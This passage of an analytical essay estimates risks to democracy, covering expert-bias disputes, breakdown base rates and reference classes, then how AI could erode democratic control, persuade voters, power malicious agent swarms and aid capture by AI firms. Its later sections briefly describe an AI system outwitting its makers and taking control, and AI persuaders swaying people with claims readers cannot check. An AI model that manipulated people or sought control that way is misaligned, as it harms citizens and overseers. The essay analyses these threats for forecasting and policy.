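A more basic objection is that the experts themselves may have become gloomier. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. If leaders everywhere were tilting elections in their own favour, they should be winning more often. Little and Meng suggest that experts who constantly read about the crisis of democracy may mark their own countries down. They also consider whether leaders have switched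 to subtler methods that only expert judgement can detect. They cannot rule out a major decline of this kind, but argue that the evidence does not establish one. In a later reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they say they wanted to provoke a debate rather than settle it.

V-Dem's researchers answer that supposedly objective indicators also involve hidden judgements, such as whether an election was competitive enough to count. They also tested the charge of bias. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own countries. To test whether global pessimism lowers experts' ratings of their own countries, the researchers asked a random half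 about the world first. If it does, this group should have given lower ratings.

On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), experts who answered the global question first rated the change in democracy in their own countries at 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey also asked about local restaurants, which should have nothing to do with democracy. The global question lowered that average from 0.71 to 0.63, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can be made more pessimistic about restaurants but keep their judgement on the subject they know.

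That conclusion is a little too reassuring. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on democracy runs from −0.11 to +0.02, so the true effect could be as large as the one on restaurants. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part, and a question asked minutes earlier is a weak substitute for ten years of alarming news. More encouragingly, the study also found that the experts' actual ratings followed their views of their own country more closely than their views of the world. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, which examines surveys of scholars about American democracy, likewise finds that participants who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the rest, though it isn't presented as a direct test of Little and Meng's hypothesis.

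The dispute matters less for the American case than for the global trend. Little and Meng's best evidence concerns elections, while the American score fell mainly because of Congress, the media and civil liberties. For other countries, forecasters can rely less on the disputed scores by pairing each question about an index with one about a visible event, such as whether an incumbent who lost an election left office.

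### How often declines end in breakdown

Of the 44 countries now in decline, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. Nord and colleagues conclude from this that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive, but they report that roughly 70% of the declines in the recent wave have been reversed.

The two figures count different things. The 54% figure (15 of 28) covers only declines that are still going on. It leaves out Poland, Brazil and Botswana, which stopped declining without breaking down, and this makes breakdown look more common than it is. There is also an error in the other direction, because eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the past two years and some of them may yet fail.

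The 70% includes countries that recovered only after a breakdown, such as Bolivia and Mauritius, and autocracies that became slightly less harsh. Benin counts as a reversal although it is still an autocracy. Zambia restored its democracy in 2022 and had lost it again by 2025. So neither figure measures the chance that a democracy now starting to decline will break down. To estimate that, researchers would have to follow every such democracy from the first year of its decline, including those that recovered.

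Most reversals of democratic decline come around the end of the first electoral cycle, and an election is often the turning point. A government that has weakened the courts but still faces a fair vote can be voted out before it completes a capture.

### Coups and self-coups

Treisman also examined how democracies have ended, using three sources: Polity, which scores political systems from −10 to +10; the Lexical Index, which records whether countries hold competitive elections; and Freedom House, which rates countries as free, partly free or not free.

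| Source | Coup | Civil war or invasion | Takeover by the elected incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity, from the early 1800s | 44% | 8% | 49% |
| Lexical Index, from the early 1800s | 51% | 10% | 39% |
| Freedom House, from 1972 | 23% | 1% | 76% |

In recent decades, incumbents have ended more democracies than soldiers have. According to Treisman, this is because coups have become much rarer, not because takeovers by incumbents have become unusually common.

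His figures allow a rough estimate of the annual rates. Between 2000 and 2018, 22 countries lost Freedom House's "free" rating. About 88 countries held it at any one time, so the rate was about 1.3% a year (22 losses in some 1,670 country-years). If coups caused 23% of these losses, the same share as since 1972, then about 0.3% of free countries lost the rating to coups each year and about 1% lost it to incumbents. Coups were becoming rarer, so 0.3% is probably too high for those years.

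It may be less wrong for the years since. V-Dem's dissenting investigators point to a return of coups in Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso, Niger and Myanmar, and complain that these have been overlooked because of the attention to the United States. Most of these coups came after Treisman's data end. They also happened in much poorer countries, and Chad was not a democracy before its coup.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne listed 457 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2010. About half succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. The list covers autocracies as well as democracies, and it leaves out self-coups because it counts only attempts to unseat the head of the executive. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois records self-coups as a separate type. To get a rate for sudden shocks as defined here, an analyst would have to take a list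 like Powell and Thyne's, remove the coups against autocrats, and add self-coups and open-ended emergency rule.

### Why nobody counts captures

A capture has no obvious date, because a captured court goes on hearing cases, whereas the world knows within hours when soldiers surround a parliament. The definition also requires control to last, which nobody can confirm until the group has kept it through at least one election. Democracy indices measure how free institutions are but don't record who controls them, so a court that takes orders from a party can get the same score as one that takes orders from a mining company.

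Analysts therefore have to rely on proxies. The closest is the incumbent takeover in Treisman's table, but this includes abrupt self-coups and leaders who soon lost power. It also excludes any capture that leaves a country just above the threshold for democracy. A stricter proxy is a decline that ended in stable autocracy, as in Russia and Turkey, though this includes only completed captures.

V-Dem's scores for individual institutions can give earlier warning. Between 2015 and 2025, election authorities lost a substantial part of their autonomy in 28 countries, and legislatures became less able to investigate the executive in 31. A narrow group would need to control these institutions, but a weak legislature may not be under anyone's control.

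Proxies can detect capture years late. Hungary's capture dates from 2011 or about 2013, depending on the test, but V-Dem counted the country as a democracy until 2018. If a company gained control of a ministry through its software, that might never show up in any of these measures. Estimates for capture therefore have to rely more on causal argument than estimates for the other two trajectories do.

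### How safe are rich, old democracies?

Treisman used a survival model to estimate how much wealth and experience protect a democracy. The model estimates the annual hazard of breakdown from a country's characteristics, including its income, its economic growth, how long it has been a democracy, how often its democracy has failed before and how democratic its neighbours are. In the version based on Polity, tripling a country's income roughly halves the hazard, and each extra percentage point of growth cuts it by about 8%.

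In an article for the political science website Good Authority, Treisman estimated the hazard of democratic failure in the United States in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000, and no democracy had ever failed with a hazard that low. His estimate was 78 times higher for Germany in 1932, the year before Hitler became chancellor, and 203 times higher for Chile in 1972, the year before Pinochet's coup.

If the American hazard was below 1 in 3,000, the German one was below 78 in 3,000, or 2.6%. The model would therefore have put German democracy's chance of surviving another year at more than 97% on the eve of its collapse. That estimate is not necessarily wrong, since about one in 40 countries in Germany's position should fail each year. But the model could not be used to identify which one, because it includes neither the Nazi party's share of the vote nor the German president's emergency powers.

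The American estimate also depends heavily on the definition of breakdown. In his 2021 paper, Treisman used data up to about 2018 and got these results:

| Event | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|
| The US falls below Polity's threshold for democracy | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| V-Dem no longer counts it as a democracy | 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400 |
| Freedom House no longer rates it "free" | 0.6%, or about 1 in 170 |
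| It fails the Lexical Index's test for elections | 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million |

Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, but uses them to show which comparisons make sense. For the American risk of democratic breakdown to match Chile's in 1972, the US economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year using Polity's measure of democracy, or 42% using V-Dem's.

Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao argued in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2022 that rich, long-established democracies can backslide without breaking down, and that people who fear for democracy in the West overlook how rarely such democracies have failed. Yascha Mounk replied in the same journal that the danger is real, because the conditions that kept these democracies stable may not last.

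Which of them is right depends on why rich democracies survive. If wealth itself protects them, for example because educated citizens can organise against a power grab, a country keeps its protection as long as it stays rich. If voters were loyal because each generation lived better than the last, a rich country with stagnant wages may already have lost its protection, and a model based on income would not show it. Past data can hardly distinguish the two explanations, because few rich democracies have stagnated for long.

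In his earlier article, Treisman wrote that no democracy had failed at an income above $22,000 per person. By 2021 that figure had risen to about $26,000, because both V-Dem and Freedom House had downgraded Hungary in 2018. One case does not refute the idea that wealth protects democracies, but it shows that the earlier figure was only the highest income at which a democracy had failed so far.

### Whether 2025 counts against Treisman

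Treisman forecast breakdown, meaning a fall below the threshold for democracy. On V-Dem's measure the United States is still an electoral democracy, so events have not contradicted his main estimate, but they have given it little support. If a reader thought his 0.04% and a higher estimate of 2% equally likely to be right, a year without a breakdown would raise her confidence in his figure from 50% to only 50.5%, because both estimates imply that most years pass without one.

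The United States' loss of liberal-democracy status is more awkward for Treisman, who modelled that event too and described the American hazard on all his measures as extremely low. It happened within a few years of his estimate. This counts against his model, although one surprise cannot refute a probability and the United States is a borderline case. The model missed the danger because it relies on inputs such as national income and years of democracy, which hardly change from one year to the next, whatever a president does. Treisman considered politicians' respect for democratic norms, but found too little data to include it and little evidence that its erosion had destroyed democracies, except where it produced a radical army.

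Nord and colleagues cite Steven Levitsky of Harvard University, who goes further and regards the American system as already a type of authoritarianism. If he is right, an event that Treisman thought would happen less than once in a thousand years happened in less than ten. A similar dispute arose over 2020, when Polity's team stopped classifying the United States as a democracy. Treisman rejected the decision as inconsistent with the team's published criteria. When an event is expected to be this rare, one disputed classification can determine whether the forecast looks accurate or badly wrong.

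### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that rich, long-established democracies have been observed for 1,500 country-years without a breakdown. This number is assumed to make the arithmetic easy. Such a record would not show that the risk of breakdown is zero, because a small risk could easily produce no breakdowns in that time.

To find the largest hazard that is still reasonably compatible with the record, let p be the annual hazard. If years are independent, the chance of no breakdown in 1,500 of them is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

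(1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ 1,500 ≈ 3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2% a year

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the bound is about 3 divided by the number of observations. Even a hazard of 0.2% a year adds up to about 2% over a decade.

The absence of failures alone therefore cannot support an estimate as low as Treisman's. To get a bound of 0.04%, he would need 7,500 country-years without a failure (3 ÷ 0.0004), five times as many as assumed here. His estimate also relies on the model, which applies a pattern found mostly among poorer countries to the richest ones.

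Even 0.2% may be too low, because the years are not independent. Data on France in 1995 add little to data on France in 1994, and a shock such as a world war or a new technology can hit every rich democracy at once. If the 1,500 country-years contain only as much information as 300 independent ones, the upper bound rises to 1%. The bound would also rise, to about 0.32%, if there had been one breakdown in 1,500 independent country-years.

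### V-Dem's forecasting model and its lapse

V-Dem once produced forecasts of democratic decline. *Varieties of Forecasts*, the working paper behind them, says no public system for anticipating such declines had existed before. The model estimated the chance that a country would drop at least one category within two years, for instance from liberal to electoral democracy or from electoral to closed autocracy. About 4% of countries do so in a typical two-year period.

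V-Dem's *V-Forecast* model used more than 400 variables on 169 countries, including records of coups and armed conflicts. The published forecast was the simple average of estimates from three machine-learning algorithms, which reduces the effect of an unusual error in any one of them. One algorithm was a regression that shrinks the weight of unhelpful variables. The other two combined many decision trees, which sort countries by a series of yes-or-no splits.

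To test the model, the team repeatedly trained it on data up to a given year and had it forecast the next two years. For the 2010s, it scored 0.85 on a measure of discrimination, meaning that if one country that dropped a category and one that did not were picked at random, the model had given the first a higher risk about 85% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. On a second measure, which penalises false alarms more heavily, the model scored 0.45, compared with 0.04 for giving every country the base rate. These are good results for rare events, but neither measure shows whether countries given a 10% risk declined 10% of the time.

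Forecasting democratic decline may not require a complex model. Treisman checked an early version of V-Dem's forecasts against what happened in 2019 and 2020, when seven electoral democracies and four liberal ones dropped a category. V-Dem's model had ranked three of the seven and three of the four among the 20 most at risk in their group. Treisman's own model, which used only a handful of variables, identified four of the seven and all four liberal democracies. The comparison slightly favours his model because he tested it after the events, although he used only earlier data.

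The forecasts have since lapsed. The website still shows risks for 2022 and 2023, so it has no estimate to compare with the American downgrade of 2025. That is a loss, because a forecast published beforehand would have shown whether using 400 variables could reveal a danger that income and experience did not.

### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to calculate a base rate. At the end of 2025, the United States belonged to several reference classes.

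| Reference class | Event | How often |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | Drops at least one V-Dem category | About 4% in two years |
| All democracies, 2000–2018, by V-Dem's measure | Becomes an autocracy | About 2.2% a year |
| "Free" countries, 2000–2018, by Freedom House's measure | Stops being "free" | About 1.3% a year |
| Rich, long-established democracies (assumed 1,500 country-years) | Breaks down | None seen; at most about 0.2% a year |
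| Democracies now in decline | Has become an autocracy | 54%, over periods of different lengths |

The second row comes from Treisman's count of 40 breakdowns, with about 95 democracies existing at a time. The rows cover different events and periods, so they can't all be compared directly, but even the two that describe breakdown in an ordinary year differ by a factor of more than ten. The descriptions in the fourth and fifth rows both fit the United States, so someone could choose the fourth to reassure Americans or the fifth to alarm them.

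The six one-year falls larger than the American one are a plainly bad reference class for forecasting what will happen in the United States. Each came with a coup or self-coup that caused it, so the class consists of breakdowns that had already happened. It doesn't show that the United States is almost certain to become an autocracy.

Among the defensible reference classes, narrower ones resemble the United States more closely but contain fewer cases. About 73% of the breakdowns in Polity's data happened in countries with less than 20 years of democracy and an income below $10,000 per person, so the rate for all democracies mostly reflects countries very unlike the United States. But using the class of rich, old democracies leaves out what happened in 2025. The ideal class would be rich, old democracies in steep decline, but there are hardly any. Hungary was rich enough, but its democracy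 was only about 20 years old when the decline began.

A forecaster can treat 0.2% and 2.2% a year as two starting points and explain why she moves from one towards the other. A steep recent decline is a reason to go above 0.2%, while wealth, federalism and courts that still rule against the president are reasons to stay below 2.2%. If she settles on 1%, she should say that it is her judgement between the two rates and not a measured figure.

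AI makes the choice harder still, because almost every country-year in these classes dates from before governments or companies had advanced AI. The historical rates are a sensible baseline only to the extent that AI leaves the causes of decline unchanged. If AI makes a slow decline or a seizure of power easier, even a perfectly measured historical rate would be too low.

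## How AI could wear democratic control down gradually

Historical rates of democratic decline come from a world in which every government needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove that need, and that people would then lose influence over their governments even if no AI system rebelled and no group tried to seize power.

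They fear a worldwide and permanent loss of human control, which goes further than gradual degradation, since a democracy can degrade for a decade and then recover. Evidence for the early steps of their argument could therefore justify worry about one country's institutions without showing that humanity is about to lose control for good.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A decisive risk is a single abrupt event, such as an AI system that outwits its makers and takes control. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, each of which looks survivable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and a loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations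 of rights. Together they weaken a society until some trigger makes it collapse.

An accumulative risk can therefore build slowly and end in a sudden collapse. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, however, there may be no collapse. Elections continue and the economy grows, but voters' choices have less and less effect on what the government does.

### The argument, premise by premise

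Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Governments, markets and other large systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems' need for human labour and thought also keeps them in line, without anyone intending it.
3. If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
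4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

The state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, provide security and apply the law. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues draw here on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their populations. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the people they come from risks a mutiny. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply rules. If software drafts and interprets the law, they have less discretion, and citizens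 may need their own AI system to contest a decision.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate the work of officials. Rival states would be doing it, and software costs less than officials and doesn't take bribes or form factions.

Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. If AI puts many people out of work, the government might support them from taxes on AI companies. This would solve the problem of income, but citizens would now depend on the government for money, when it used to depend on them. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules.

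### How well the premises hold up

Governments respond to people they don't need as well as to those they do. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. So elections can protect people whose labour the state could do without. But the example isn't conclusive, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and want the same benefits. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which most people's work wasn't needed.

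The claim that AI will replace labour is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to more complex ones, but AI may do those too. Even if it does, the change may come in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. During that stage governments would still need some people, though fewer than before.

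The main evidence that a government stops listening to people it no longer needs comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, uses this comparison to warn that governments will lose their incentive to look after workers if they tax AI instead. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia. The Gulf monarchies provide for their citizens without letting them choose the government, so the comparison is better evidence that people would lose political power than that they would become poor.

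But those monarchies were not democracies before they found oil, so we can learn little from them about how an existing democracy would respond. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. But it also taxes wages heavily, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a government can do without that revenue.

Some invented numbers illustrate how far a democracy would have to go to resemble a rentier state. Suppose labour receives 60% of national income and the owners of capital receive 40%, and the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. It collects 18% of national income from wages and 8% from capital, so wages supply 69% of its revenue. If AI cuts labour's share to 40%, each source brings in 12%. Wages now supply half the revenue, and the total has fallen from 26% to 24% of national income. To recover the loss from capital alone, the government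 would have to raise the tax rate on capital income to about 23%. Wages would then still supply 46% of revenue, even after a drop in labour's share far larger than any in the past century.

The idea that failures reinforce one another rests mostly on historical examples. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. The industry did great harm, but many governments later banned its advertising and smoking became less acceptable, so the example also shows that a society can recover.

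People routinely delegate decisions, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers dangerous when they permanently lose any means to change the goals, rules or authority they have handed over. A ministry that uses software to rank benefit claims avoids this danger as long as it could switch the software off and still process the claims.

### Would people let it happen?

In a critique published in August 2026, Jedlička argues that gradual accounts describe how AI would push people aside but hardly consider how people would react. He finds that they include only feedback loops that make matters worse, contain almost no political conflict, and assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. He expects that some groups will come to depend on AI for their living and defend it, while others will lose work or freedom and organise against it. Hollywood writers, for example, went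 on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. He also expects the European Union, with its stricter laws and stronger welfare states, to follow a different path from the United States or China.

The critique is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They argue that any company or country that holds back will lose ground to those that don't. Jedlička's historical cases don't refute this, because they suggest that resistance is likely but not that it would succeed. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, but he concedes that such revolts often had only a brief direct impact. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

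Two other papers from 2026 suggest reasons why the resistance might not come. *Memetic Capture* argues that culture shapes what people want, so they would experience a cultural change brought about by AI as a change in their tastes, not a loss. This is hard to test, because a contented public would be consistent both with the theory and with there being no problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that emergencies keep taking up the government's attention while slower damage continues unnoticed.

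Voters, courts and firms have corrected course before. Elections have often halted a democratic decline, and courts can hold people and companies responsible for what their machines do. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) mentions an airline that tried to avoid blame for its chatbot's bad advice by calling the chatbot a legal entity responsible for its own decisions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that defence in 2024 and made the airline pay, which gives other firms a reason to check what their chatbots tell customers.

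Elections are a weaker remedy for a gradual loss of democratic control to AI than for a leader who attacks the courts. Voters can remove that leader, but if they replace a government that relies on AI, the next one inherits the same software and the same financial reasons for using it.

AI could also make democracies work better. Summerfield and colleagues pair each danger with an opportunity. In one experiment they review, an AI system suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. The participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and when they did, the conversations improved and the two sides showed each other more respect. In another, an AI system wrote statements summarising a group's views, and the group preferred them to statements written by people. Governments could use similar tools to consult thousands of citizens at once, or to explain to people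 what they are entitled to. These results also come from experiments, and they don't show that a parliament would act on what such a consultation found.

### What the persuasion experiments found

The best measurements of AI's political influence concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford between October 2025 and May 2026. They included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation about it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

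| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The AI systems seem to have won because they wrote more and replied faster. They answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to human speed and length, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were getting their facts wrong.

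In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

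### From an experiment to an election

None of these experiments measured votes. To see what the results might mean for an election, suppose a party gets 10% of voters to complete one such conversation, and each point of agreement raises the chance of voting for the party by one percentage point. Both assumptions are invented and generous. The party would gain 13 × 0.1 = 1.3 points of the vote if the conversations took place just before the election, but only about 0.2 points if they took place ten months earlier. The larger gain could decide a close race, since taking 1.3 points from a single opponent changes the margin by 2.6. But the opponent can use AI too, and few voters will spend 14 minutes debating policy with a campaign unless somebody pays them.

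Actual elections provide much less evidence. Summerfield and colleagues, writing in 2024, list deepfakes (fabricated audio or video) meant to influence elections in seven countries, including India, Slovakia and the United States, but they found little evidence that these changed any result. The deepfakes may still have had an effect, because each election happens only once, without a control group, and a shift of half a point would be too small to separate from the other reasons people change their votes.

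Even if AI changed an election result, that would not necessarily weaken democracy, because campaigns are supposed to persuade voters. The damage to institutions would come later, for example if a government that had won by deception could no longer be voted out, or if the losing side stopped accepting results.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. A swarm posing as thousands of citizens could make a fringe opinion look like the majority's, harass a journalist until she gives up, or spread doubts about an electoral commission until postponing an election seems reasonable.

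The threat was still largely theoretical when the journal *Science* published the paper in January 2026. Schroeder and colleagues call these routes to harm conditional claims. Their main historical case is a Russian organisation's 2016 propaganda campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed on human operators. Some elements of the threat already exist. A pro-Kremlin network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, though neither example shows a swarm changing how an institution works.

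### What would change the estimate

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including labour's share of income, AI's share of the economy, the complexity of new laws and the role of AI in legal decisions. Four indicators, some from that list, would differ depending on whether gradual degradation was under way.

| Indicator | Would make gradual degradation more likely | Would make it less likely |
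|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | It falls for years, and fastest in the industries that use the most AI | It holds steady even though most firms use AI |
| Tax base | Wages supply less of the revenue, and the government then neglects services that voters want | Wages supply less of the revenue, but spending still follows elections |
| Automated decisions | Officials cannot explain them or overturn them | Officials give correct reasons, and appeals succeed |
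| Persuasion | Repeated conversations have lasting effects on real votes | The effects fade, or rival campaigns cancel them out |

Labour's share of income is the easiest of these indicators to measure, but it is the hardest to interpret because it can also fall when firms move production abroad or face less competition. The tax base shows whether a government could raise enough revenue while ignoring its citizens, but not whether it is ignoring them. Both should therefore be treated as weak evidence until the government also starts treating people differently.

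Officials' ability to explain decisions is closer to the harm itself, and an auditor could measure it. Each year she could pick 200 refused benefit claims at random, ask the responsible official to explain each refusal, and have an independent reviewer compare the explanation with the file. Suppose officials explain 180 correctly in the first year and 120 three years later. That drop from 90% to 60%, with margins of error of about four and seven points, is very unlikely to be due to chance. A forecaster who relied on the Liberal Democracy Index alone could miss it, because the index doesn't measure whether officials understand the decisions they sign and might not move at all.

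The auditor could also ask the ministry to process a week's claims without the software. If the ministry no longer has enough trained staff to do so, a new minister who wanted to abandon the system would first have to rebuild the department.

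## How AI could help a small group take control, by capture or by sudden seizure

A ministry that can no longer work without its software depends on whoever supplies it. If the supplier persistently uses that dependence to decide what the ministry does, gradual degradation has turned into capture. AI could also help a small group seize power within days, by doing work that plotters have always needed many willing people to do. The evidence on capture comes mostly from older industries and from research on lobbying. There is no known attempt at an AI-assisted coup, so claims about that risk rest only on argument.

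### State capture and regulatory capture

Economists began to measure state capture in the 1990s, when powerful businessmen in Russia and Ukraine were buying laws. In *Seize the state, seize the day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) define it as firms shaping laws and regulations through private payments to officials and politicians. They distinguish it from influence, where firms shape the rules without paying, and from administrative corruption, where firms pay petty bribes to change how officials apply existing rules. For example, a company that bribes an inspector to ignore a broken fire door commits administrative corruption, while one that pays members of parliament to abolish the fire code has captured part of the state.

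Their data came from a 1999 survey of firms in post-communist countries, which asked about the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court decisions, among other things. According to Kaufmann's later review of the field, *State Capture Matters*, Russia, Ukraine and Azerbaijan had very high levels of capture by the late 1990s, while the Baltic states had largely avoided it. In captured economies, firms without influence grew and invested at about half the rate of competitive firms elsewhere.

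Researchers have since widened the concept to include politicians and parties as possible captors, as in South Africa, where a judicial inquiry used it to investigate President Jacob Zuma and the Gupta family. Capture can also be legal, because people who write the law can permit what they do. Advanced economies look worse on Kaufmann's own index of capture, which covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022, than on conventional measures of corruption. The index can't provide the missing base rate for capture, because it measures how far a country's rules favour the powerful, not when a group took control. It also takes many of its variables from V-Dem, so a forecaster who treated the two as independent evidence would count the same expert ratings twice.

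Regulatory capture is a narrower form of capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want and benefit from it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, quotes a broad definition by Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, almost every successful lobbying campaign is capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires industry to co-opt regulation so that it puts private welfare above public welfare.

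An AI company could capture its regulator without capturing the whole democracy. Even if the company dictated every rule the regulator wrote, voters could still replace the government and judges could still rule against the company. But the regulator is one of the bodies that could stop the company from taking more control, so capturing it makes a wider capture easier.

### What AI adds to the old methods

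*Law Proofing the Future* identifies three features that make AI prone to regulatory capture: fast innovation, resources concentrated in a few firms, and regulators who know far less than the firms do. Few industries have all three to this degree, though none is unique to AI.

When a government depends on a supplier, the supplier has leverage up to roughly the cost of leaving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tax authority could move to another AI supplier within a month for £20 million. By threatening to withdraw, its current supplier could win concessions worth up to about £20 million. If the move would take two years and cost £500 million, the supplier might win an exemption from an inconvenient rule without making a threat. Governments have long depended on arms makers and software companies in this way. An AI supplier could have a further advantage, because its system may draft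 the options a minister chooses from. In Europe, firms also help to apply the law. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* (2026) reports on a study in which Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that EU policy gives large technology companies a growing part in implementing the rules meant to govern them.

AI companies also lobby and spend money on politics, as oil companies and banks do. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in the AI company Mistral and an adviser to it. It also cites the $250 million that Elon Musk gave to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, and the tens of millions of dollars that backers from the technology industry have pledged to a new super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit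 on American elections. With AI, a company could send a detailed, tailored technical submission to every consultation in every state capital, more than officials could check. But its opponents can use the same tools, and a charity that could never afford a lobbyist may gain more from them than a company that already has many.

Control of information is harder to observe. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 media articles in which companies were by far the most quoted voices on AI, and no civil society group was among the top 25. This is weak evidence of control, since reporters naturally quote the companies that release the products. An AI assistant that millions of voters ask about politics would be a more powerful means of control. Its owner could change the answers with a single update, and outsiders might take months to notice because each conversation is private. Jackson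 and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, predict that AI may worsen the concentration of wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains. Their prediction closely matches capture, but nobody has yet measured such an effect.

Finally, a company may know things about its AI systems that no government knows. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, in which only the developer has access to a system. The most advanced systems exist inside companies first. A company that uses them to speed up its own research could extend its lead over competitors and have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. Stix and colleagues fear that power could accumulate without anyone outside noticing, and then disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. They acknowledge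 that very little is public about how companies use their systems internally, so they cannot show that this is happening, and companies' critics cannot easily rule it out.

This secrecy is partly a matter of law, and lawmakers can change it. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU and found that the word "deploy" could usually be interpreted to include internal use. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, goes further and requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials can then question these summaries, although the companies still write them.

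### What studies of AI firms' influence have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about what capture of AI policy would look like and how industry might achieve it. Interviews like these are useful for listing the possible channels of influence that specialists worry about, but they don't measure how often capture occurs.

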